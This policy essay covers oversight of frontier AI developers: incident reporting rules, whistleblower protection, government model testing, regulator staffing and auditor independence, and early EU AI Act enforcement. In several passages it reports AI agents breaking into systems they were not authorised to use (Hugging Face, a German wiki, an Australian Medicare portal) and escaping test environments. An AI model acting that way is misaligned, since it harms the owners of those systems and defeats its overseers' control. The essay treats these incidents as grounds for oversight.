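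A separate incident suggests that regulators can get reports through the European channel. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had notified the European Commission about agents that hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when the notice arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly. Fortune found that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

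Australia's existing rules on data breaches did little to help because they mainly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. This works when a bank discovers an intruder in its own systems. In the Medicare case, the developer of the intruding agent knew about the access, but the agency that ran the portal did not. AI laws need to require developers to notify the victim as well as the regulator, and governments need a contact point staffed around the clock.

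SB 53's 15-day limit, had it applied, would have required notice before 10 September only if OpenAI had discovered the access before 26 August. A 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days. Even 72 hours may be too long for victims whose systems are still open to attack. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. A sensible rule would require a short warning to the victim within hours, a first report to the regulator within 72 hours and a full account later.

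The Australian review does not settle these details. Its third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot see how the agencies reached their recommendations.

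### Incidents before release

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, shows why reporting duties should not wait for a product launch. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation involving an unreleased model. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's later technical report says that OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, so the victim noticed before the developer did. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, quoted in The National (2026), criticised OpenAI for presenting the episode as a partnership when Hugging Face had caught its agents.

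A transparency report due at release would have come too late to warn Hugging Face. SB 53's incident rules cover unreleased models, but they require harm so severe that most intrusions during testing would not qualify. A better trigger for reporting is an AI system's unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whether the system is in training, under evaluation, in internal use or on sale. The law should not distinguish between these stages, because accounts of the same incident can disagree about when it happened. In the Medicare case, The Straits Times, citing OpenAI, said the access happened during an evaluation, while AFP said it happened during training.

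### Employees who come forward

Employees can reveal things that official filings are unlikely to contain, such as a manager's decision to leave out a bad result. They are also the best protection against a company that does not report. But they may see only part of a project, and some will stay silent for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

SB 53 bars retaliation against covered employees who disclose a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. It lets these employees sue but gives the public no such right. Once an employee proves a violation, the company must show that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

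The Act's special whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the training system and sees that someone has deleted a log might not be covered. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but that law may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS. Protection should depend on what a person knows, not on their job title, and should extend to contractors.

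### Testing by agreement or by right

A government with direct access to a model can measure what it does instead of relying on written accounts. In the United States, such access depends on agreements between companies and CAISI, the federal testing centre. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026 on testing before release, joining Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Trump administration briefly considered something stronger after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access.

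Voluntary testing can start without legislation, and a company may speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine it. But the company can also stop taking part. Mondaq reports that, in what it calls a first for a major model, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The article gives no reason, and the decision is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a danger. Still, Anthropic's decision alone kept the British government from testing one of the strongest models before its release.

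Compulsory access would remove developers' choice over whether to let regulators test their models, but it would not guarantee a useful test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases.

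The law would also need to define access. A tester who receives only the public version of a model, two days before launch, can learn how well its refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. The legal right to access should cover a version without refusals, the tools that the company's own staff use with the model, and enough time to repeat surprising results. Even then, testing before release cannot show what customers will do later or how the company uses the model internally. The EU has gone further than the United States here, since the European Commission can formally demand information and access to models.

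A reasonable arrangement would keep cooperation voluntary for research and early experiments but make access compulsory for the most capable models. Scientists could still work informally with companies, and companies could not avoid testing of those models by withdrawing their cooperation.

### The costs of telling the government more

Companies have legitimate trade secrets, and a full account of a safety test might reveal some of them, such as how a developer trained its model. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as these concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years. Redaction protects secrets from competitors, but a regulator needs to read the unredacted version, at least in a sample of cases, to find out whether companies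 are also redacting embarrassing results.

Compulsory reports can also expose a company to punishment. According to Information Age, the Australian review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. A developer's own incident report could then become evidence against it. The American constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals, not corporations, so it would not usually let a company refuse to report. But an executive who fears prosecution still has a strong reason to describe an incident vaguely or to delay the investigation that would reveal it.

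Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging people to report problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Australia's government is expected to give AI companies some protection for timely reports, according to Head Topics. The protection should cover only the act of reporting, so that a regulator could still penalise recklessness that it proves from other evidence. Otherwise a company could cause serious harm and avoid punishment by reporting it.

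A wider definition of an incident gives a regulator more reports to sort. OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by October. Suppose ten developers each filed three reports a month, for a total of 360 a year. If each report took an official ten working days to investigate, investigating them all would take 3,600 days, or 16 full-time officials working 225 days a year. If officials instead spent half a day sorting each report and investigated only one in ten, the work would take 540 days, or between two and three full-time officials.

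That saving depends on choosing the right tenth. Officials should look first at whether the danger is continuing, whether other companies' models could cause the same harm, and whether the developer still understands what happened. Minor events can go into a monthly file, because 30 similar near misses may be more informative than any one of them. The scheme also needs clear terms. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed its 2022 law on cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but Mondaq's guide for company lawyers lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. A company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished its investigation.

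OpenAI and Anthropic have welcomed mandatory reporting, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it would set "clear expectations". Their support makes a law easier to pass, but the companies may have a narrower duty in mind than the public does. AI Central's commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* complains that the companies involved in the Hugging Face incident wrote much of the political response to it. Legislators can accept the companies' help with forms and data formats and still decide for themselves what developers must report.

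A collection of incident reports would be a valuable target for spies and criminals because it would describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. With so few frontier developers, though, readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes. A regulator can limit the damage from a leak by collecting less. Its staff can inspect the most sensitive test data on the developer's premises and take away only their findings, and they can wait until a weakness is fixed before including its technical details in a report.

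## Building the capacity to check compliance

A regulator that receives a developer's test results still has to judge them. Suppose a company reports that its new model gives novices no significant help with a pathogen. An evaluator has to notice that the trial had only 20 people in each group, and a biologist has to judge whether the tasks resembled real laboratory work. A lawyer has to know whether the regulator can demand the raw data. An investigator may have to find out whether the company ran a second trial and did not report it.

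### What a competent supervisor needs

The EU's latest recruitment drive covers most of the roles involved in checking compliance. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027 in four groups: technology specialists, legal officers, paralegals and operations specialists. The technology specialists would build and run evaluations and join the teams that investigate possible breaches. The Commission is looking for people who know how to protect model weights, assess what a model could do in a cyberattack, or judge biological and nuclear risks. Operations specialists would sort incoming messages, keep track of each company and flag missed deadlines. It is easy to leave operations staff out of a budget, and the scientists then end up doing their work.

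The office's contracts last one year at first and six years at most, only EU citizens can apply, and the call for applications made the posts conditional on the 2027 budget. A researcher with an offer from a developer has little reason to take one of these posts instead, and the office will lose people just when they have learned how each company works.

Evaluators also need computing power. If a cyber evaluation has 200 tasks and a model attempts each one ten times at $50 per attempt, testing one model costs $100,000 and testing 40 costs $4 million. At $500 per attempt, which is more realistic for tasks that take a model many hours, testing 40 models costs $40 million. These prices are invented, but they show why a regulator can't budget for computing as a routine office expense.

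A regulator needs secure facilities because it will run dangerous models as well as store sensitive reports. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so anyone who tests a model with its refusals switched off must be able to contain it.

European evaluators also have trouble getting access to US models, which hiring cannot solve. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. It took the EU months to test Mythos, and an EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

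A supervisor has to be independent of the companies it checks. Its staff should not own shares in them, and anyone who leaves to join a developer should wait before dealing with former colleagues at the supervisor. The supervisor should still be allowed to hire from industry, because many of the people who have tested a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one.

### How many people regulators have

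Counts of the AI Office's staff differ. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The European Commission's website lists more than 125. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

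The AI Office's safety and compliance units had a combined 71 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Not all of them work on frontier models. The office also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. It has opened separate complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, but they are not full-time inspectors.

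The EU's AI Office is growing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported plans for 53 more people, and Fortune (2026) wrote of 38 the following July. These figures may include some of the same posts, so adding them could overstate the growth. Eight think tanks have asked for an enforcement staff of 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech trade site AI Founders.

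Regulators can find it as hard to fill posts as to fund them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had attracted some strong researchers, including one from Google and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. But it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser job had closed in December 2024. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

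Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, says staffing falls far short of what the risks require. A Commission spokesman calls the rules "fully fit for purpose", but even good rules need enough people to enforce them. A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

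Britain has spent more than the EU on technical staff. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, whereas the EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million. In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as in the EU's safety unit. In the United States, Congress let the institute that later became CAISI spend up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year. Once salaries were included, that would not have covered even the cheaper half of a serious testing programme.

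New York's Department of Financial Services and California's Office of Emergency Services are large agencies, but most of their staff have nothing to do with AI, so total headcount is a poor guide to their capacity to check compliance. A better measure is the number and qualifications of the staff who work on frontier developers, which both states should report every year.

### A sizing example

A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean. Suppose $D$ developers each make $M$ major releases a year, a review of one release takes $w$ person-weeks, and an employee works $h$ weeks a year after holidays, illness and training. The number of full-time reviewers is

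$$S = \frac{D \times M \times w}{h}$$

With 8 developers, 5 releases each, 30 person-weeks per review and 44 working weeks, the reviews take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 people.

| Assumptions | Developers | Releases each | Person-weeks per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few releases, light reviews | 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| Starting case | 8 | 5 | 30 | 27 |
| Deeper reviews | 8 | 5 | 60 | 55 |
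| More developers | 15 | 5 | 30 | 51 |
| More of everything | 15 | 8 | 60 | 164 |

The regulator controls only one of these assumptions, the depth of the review, which it can vary by release. Ten thorough reviews of 60 person-weeks each and 30 light reviews of 10 person-weeks each would take 900 person-weeks, or about 20 people. The regulator can achieve that saving only if it can tell in advance which releases need a thorough review.

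An agency staffed for the average workload will also be short of people when reviews overlap. Suppose each review in the starting case occupies five people for six weeks. Of 27 employees, about 23 are at work at any time, enough for four full teams. If releases come at random, at least five reviews will be under way about half the time. An agency of 47 could staff eight teams and would need a ninth only about 5% of the time. In practice, companies often release models in response to one another, which makes the peaks higher. During a peak, a regulator with no spare staff must either delay a release or let a model through with a hurried check.

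None of this includes investigations. An investigation that occupies six people for nine months takes 234 person-weeks. Sorting incident reports, inspecting security and revising standards need still more staff.

On the example's figures, reviewing five releases a year from each of the ten or so companies that received the Commission's safety questions would take 34 people, nearly everyone in the safety unit. So far the office has mostly asked questions, which takes much less work than checking the answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups ask the EU to build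 the capacity to verify what companies declare about their computing use and evaluation results.

Even the largest figure in the table would make for a small agency compared with regulators of aviation or medicine. This supports Ball's point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government can oversee the frontier without massively expanding its own capacity, because so few companies work there. Ball nonetheless thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and prefers private bodies.

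### Outside auditors as extra capacity

Independent audits can bring in skilled people without adding them to the public payroll. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. If eight developers each needed an audit of 40 person-weeks, the auditors would do the work of about seven full-time officials, but Illinois would still need someone who could recognise a bad audit.

Other legislatures have hesitated to require outside evaluation. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but that fierce opposition led to its removal. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, also includes it but is not close to passing. According to Saxena, U.S. Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates already supported auditing. Such agreement is easier to reach before anyone decides who picks the auditor and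 what happens after a bad report.

The federal FRONTIER bill would preempt state audit rules and rely on licensed verifiers to judge whether safeguards are adequate, which takes much scarcer skills than a compliance audit. The government would need fewer experts of its own, but they would have to be just as skilled, because the Commerce Department would still have to know enough about testing to refuse a licence to a verifier with poor methods.

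Two California bills, described here as they stood before the legislature in 2025, address different parts of the problem. SB 813 would let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register is cheap and lets the state see who is doing audits, but enrolment does not prove that an auditor is competent.

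Anthropic and OpenAI have offered something closer to continuous inspection. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These evaluators can see how a company uses a model before release, and can ask an engineer why a test disappeared from the schedule. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Placing two evaluators at each of eight developers, with cover for absences, would take about 19 people.

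The nuclear inspectors, however, work for the government and do not need the plant owner's permission to stay. An evaluator who is there by invitation may hesitate to write a report that would make the developer withdraw the invitation. METR's experience with redactions and approval of its published findings shows how much a developer can control even when it cooperates. The pledges would be much more useful if a law guaranteed the evaluators access, let them report to a regulator without the company's approval, and, to keep them from becoming too friendly with a company's staff, required them to move to another company every few years.

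The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker still. The companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave. The accord may still get companies used to being audited, which would make a later law less disruptive.

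### Regulatory markets, step by step

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield gave private oversight its best-known design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that outcome.
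3. The law requires each developer to hire a licensed regulator, but lets the developer choose which one.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete on price and method.
5. The government checks the private regulators' results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that falls short.

Private regulators are attractive because they can pay market salaries and change their methods in weeks. They also have a reason to pay for research into better tests, which would give them an advantage over rivals.

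Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which developers who opt in and meet a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Several authorised bodies would compete, which Ball argues is essential because nobody yet knows which approach works. But if a customer used a certified model to attack a hospital, the victims could lose their claim against the developer. The least careful companies, which a regulator most needs to check, might also stay out. The compulsory version avoids that second problem.

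Both versions depend on someone being able to tell good private regulators from bad ones. A government can do this tolerably well for cars by counting crashes. With frontier models, a careless verifier may oversee ten years without a catastrophe, so counting catastrophes would not reliably identify the bad verifiers.

A government could instead test verifiers on models in which it has planted hidden dangers. Suppose it plants 20 and fails any verifier that misses four or more. A verifier that finds 95% of such dangers would fail about 2% of the time, while one that finds 70% would fail about 89% of the time. The government would need its own skilled evaluators to build the test models, and real dangers may differ from planted ones. Still, officials would learn far more from this test than from reading a verifier's description of its methods.

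### When the company chooses its auditor

The main way for private oversight to fail is simple. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and other clients will hear about it. Let $f$ be the yearly fee, $T$ the number of years the contract would otherwise last and $q$ the chance that a bad report ends it. Let $d$ be the chance that someone later discovers a cover-up, and $L$ what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays when

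$$dL > qfT$$

Suppose an auditor earns \$5 million a year from a developer, has six years left on the contract, and faces a 50% chance of dismissal if it reports a violation. Reporting the violation would then cost the auditor an expected \$15 million in fees. If one in ten cover-ups is discovered, the penalty for a cover-up must exceed \$150 million to make honest reporting more profitable. Many auditors are honest anyway, but a safety regime should not depend on that.

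The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected half the plants, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy.

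Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring a model's capabilities, and repeat tests of a model may give different results even when everyone is honest. But that uncertainty makes it easier for an auditor who depends on a client to favour it, so the conflict of interest is probably at least as serious for AI.

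Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the inequality. Licensing raises the penalty for lying, because an auditor that is caught can lose its whole business. Spot checks by the licensing authority raise the chance of discovery. The United States adopted this approach for company accounts after Enron collapsed. Since 2002 a public board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies, and the law limits the consulting work those firms can sell to the same clients. An AI licence should contain a similar limit, because an evaluator that also hopes to sell a developer safety advice could lose that fee too if its findings displease the developer.

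Rotating auditors shortens the contract, so with one year left instead of six, the penalty in the example has to exceed only \$25 million. EU law generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years. A shorter limit would suit frontier AI, but each new auditor has to learn a complicated system from the beginning, and there may not be enough qualified firms to rotate through. Changing the lead evaluator while keeping the firm is an easier compromise, though the firm still wants to keep its client.

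Holding auditors liable in court raises the penalty for a bad audit. But if auditors faced unlimited claims after a catastrophe, few would take the work and no insurer would cover them. Capping their liability, with a higher cap for deliberate concealment, would keep most of the incentive to audit well.

Having the regulator assign auditors protects their independence most, because companies can neither choose nor dismiss them. But it removes some of the competition that Clark and Hadfield want, and the regulator may assign a team that does not understand the model. A regulator could instead let auditors compete for licences on the quality of their tests, then assign the licensed auditors to companies. Licensing and spot checks may be enough for compliance audits, which many firms could do. The case for assignment is much stronger when auditors must judge whether safeguards against a biological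 attack are adequate.

### Fees and salaries

Suppose an agency employs 100 people at \$300,000 each a year, including offices and pensions, and spends \$20 million a year on computing. It would cost \$50 million a year. If eight developers split this equally, each would pay \$6.25 million, or 1.25% of revenue for a company just above \$500 million. Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would be fairer to the smaller developers.

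Regulated companies often pay for their own supervision. New York's Department of Financial Services charges banks and insurers for its costs, and fees on listed companies and brokers pay for the board that inspects American auditors. Fees protect a regulator from yearly budget fights, but they can make it dependent on the companies it supervises. The legislature should set the fees by formula, so that no developer can threaten to withhold money.

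Regulators that charge fees should also be careful about the deadlines they promise in return. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to hire reviewers, and the agency has accepted target times for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the agency disputed their data. An AI developer that pays for a review will also want a deadline. A regulator can promise to start the review quickly without committing to a finish date.

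Salaries are a harder problem. Ordinary US federal pay stops just below \$200,000, and Britain's institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. A government can't match them, but it doesn't need to if the work is interesting and the gap is bearable. American bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission already have higher pay scales than the ordinary federal one. Paying 30 specialists an extra \$150,000 each would cost \$4.5 million, or 9% of the agency's budget in the example. That is a small cost if it lets the regulator check the auditors' work instead of trusting it. Colleagues on normal pay may resent the difference, so the agency should reserve the higher scale for skills it has tried and failed to hire.

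### AI tools for the regulator

Regulators can also use AI to do more with their existing staff. A model could compare successive versions of a safety framework, search test logs for gaps or sort incident reports. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on how courts and legislatures control expert agencies whose work they can't fully judge. These institutions delegate for limited purposes, require reasons and an established procedure, let the public take part, and keep some decisions for themselves. By the same logic, an AI system could research where to set a risk threshold, but an accountable person would decide whether to accept the threshold.

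The comparison is weaker when it comes to giving reasons. Courts expect an agency to give its real reasons, and a judge can examine the record behind them. A model can produce a fluent explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will make them easier to inspect than officials are. That may happen, but Uuk notes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

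Checking a sample of a tool's decisions can easily miss serious errors. Suppose a tool sorts 360 incident reports a year, 36 of them serious, and wrongly dismisses two of the serious ones. If officials reread a random tenth of the dismissed reports, they have only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. It would be safer to set the tool to send any doubtful report to officials and accept more false alarms. Officials should also avoid relying on a developer's own model to assess that developer, since a hidden flaw in the model could affect both the evidence and the assessment of it.

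### Does a large agency favour incumbents?

Critics of regulation argue that a bigger agency helps the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford compliance departments and already know the officials. A \$5 million audit costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns \$500 million and 0.01% for one that earns \$50 billion. Agencies also tend to defend their budgets, and one with 160 people will look for enough work to keep them all employed.

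Fixed compliance costs are a concern whether the agency is large or small. Limiting the expensive duties to the largest developers and basing fees on revenue both help. Publicly funded tests that any company can run would help newcomers more than incumbents, because incumbents have already built their own.

A well-staffed agency can be better for competition than a short-staffed one with the same powers, which makes the argument about size less convincing. A short-staffed regulator has to rely on the companies' explanations, and the largest companies can supply the most persuasive ones. It also takes longer to review models. An established developer can sell its existing models while it waits, but a new company with one product may run out of money.

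Using private verifiers does not remove the problem either. If only three or four firms obtain a licence and each earns most of its income from the same few developers, a new developer may wait longest and pay most. A licensing authority could require verifiers to publish their prices and accept smaller clients, though this would add more rules.

Nothing fully resolves the worry that agencies grow beyond their purpose, but a legislature can tie staff numbers to the published workload, so that fewer releases or lighter reviews mean fewer posts. It can also have an outside body check every few years whether the reviews find anything the companies missed. It should interpret the results carefully, because a year without findings might mean that companies have become safer or that reviewers have become worse. Planting dangers for reviewers to find is one of the few ways to tell the difference.

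## Using enforcement powers

Suppose a regulator's evaluators discover that a company left a bad test result out of its safety report. Officials could ask for an explanation, demand the company's records, test the model themselves, order changes, stop sales or impose a fine. The stronger responses need better evidence and are more likely to end up in court.

### The enforcement ladder

The best-known theory of how to choose between these responses comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. Some companies break a rule because they misunderstand it, some because they lack the competence to follow it, and some because they have calculated that breaking it is profitable. A regulator often can't tell at first which kind it faces. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore advise regulators to start with persuasion,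 escalate if the company doesn't cooperate, and ease off once it does.

Regulators have reason to try persuasion first. It takes few resources, and punishing a company that was trying to comply makes it less willing to help next time. But persuasion works best when the regulator has severe sanctions in reserve. The regulator also needs moderate sanctions, because a threat to shut down a large company over a missing document isn't credible.

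The EU's powers over general-purpose models follow this pattern. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before formally requesting information. *Article 92* covers evaluations of the model itself, and *Article 93* covers corrective measures, up to withdrawing or recalling a model. *Article 101* covers fines.

| Step | What justifies it | Known use against model providers by early December 2026 |
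|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | A question or a possible misunderstanding | Yes |
| Information request (Article 91) | Officials need evidence to judge compliance | Yes, from August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The documents are not enough, or a systemic risk needs investigation | None announced |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | A breach, or serious concern after an evaluation | None announced |
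| Market restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Milder measures would not contain the danger | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | None announced |

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for a misleading answer without evaluating its model. A fine punishes a past breach, so the Commission must show that the company was at fault. Officials may also need to impose market restrictions to protect people from future harm, even when nobody is to blame.

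Responsive regulation suits frontier AI in that the same few companies deal with the regulator year after year, so each side can respond to how the other behaved last time. But the regulator has to be able to tell whether a company is cooperating, which is hard when the company holds most of the evidence. Gradual escalation also takes time, but Braithwaite treats starting with persuasion as a presumption that a regulator can set aside when the danger is serious enough, and a model helping someone attack hospitals would be such a case.

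### The EU's first four months

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its powers began on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission adopted detailed procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so that the provider doesn't learn the tests.

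Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first information requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the Commission's statements rule that out. On 26 August, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A spokesman confirmed the requests the same day, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Both statements are consistent with 24 August, the Monday of that week.

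The requests covered safety and security, as well as copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, including how they would stop a person or an AI system from stealing a model. They also had to describe how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen said the questions about copyright and training data went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored the Commission's earlier informal enquiries.

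Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer. Mondaq describes the same distinction for the AI systems the office supervises directly.

The position is less clear for general-purpose models. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, including a simple one. In practice, according to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and a company risks a fine only if it ignores both. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that every company replied, so the difference hasn't mattered so far.

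On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the incident reports the companies had filed did not give the Commission a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

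No formal finding or fine against a model provider had been reported by early December. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that information requests are preliminary to any formal investigation, although headlines in October described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. Virkkunen told reporters in November that an investigation was possible but did not announce one.

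The office also receives complaints, which are allegations, not findings. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that two of the office's three channels require complainants to give their names. If a company that builds on another company's model files a complaint that leads to formal proceedings, the Commission cannot close the case without letting that company comment.

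A case over the escaped agents would be legally difficult. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. A company could argue that the Act regulates only models on the European market, which would exclude an unreleased model being tested in the United States. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That reply is strongest if the company already sells an earlier version of the same model in Europe.

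The Act's transition rules further limit the choice of cases. According to EUbusiness, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

### Pressure to act early, and pressure not to

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wants the office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. Uuk reports that in November, three other organisations asked EU leaders to take every further step after the information requests, including fines and removal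 from the market.

The US government has objected to EU fines on American companies. In July the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke trade retaliation regardless of the merits of the case.

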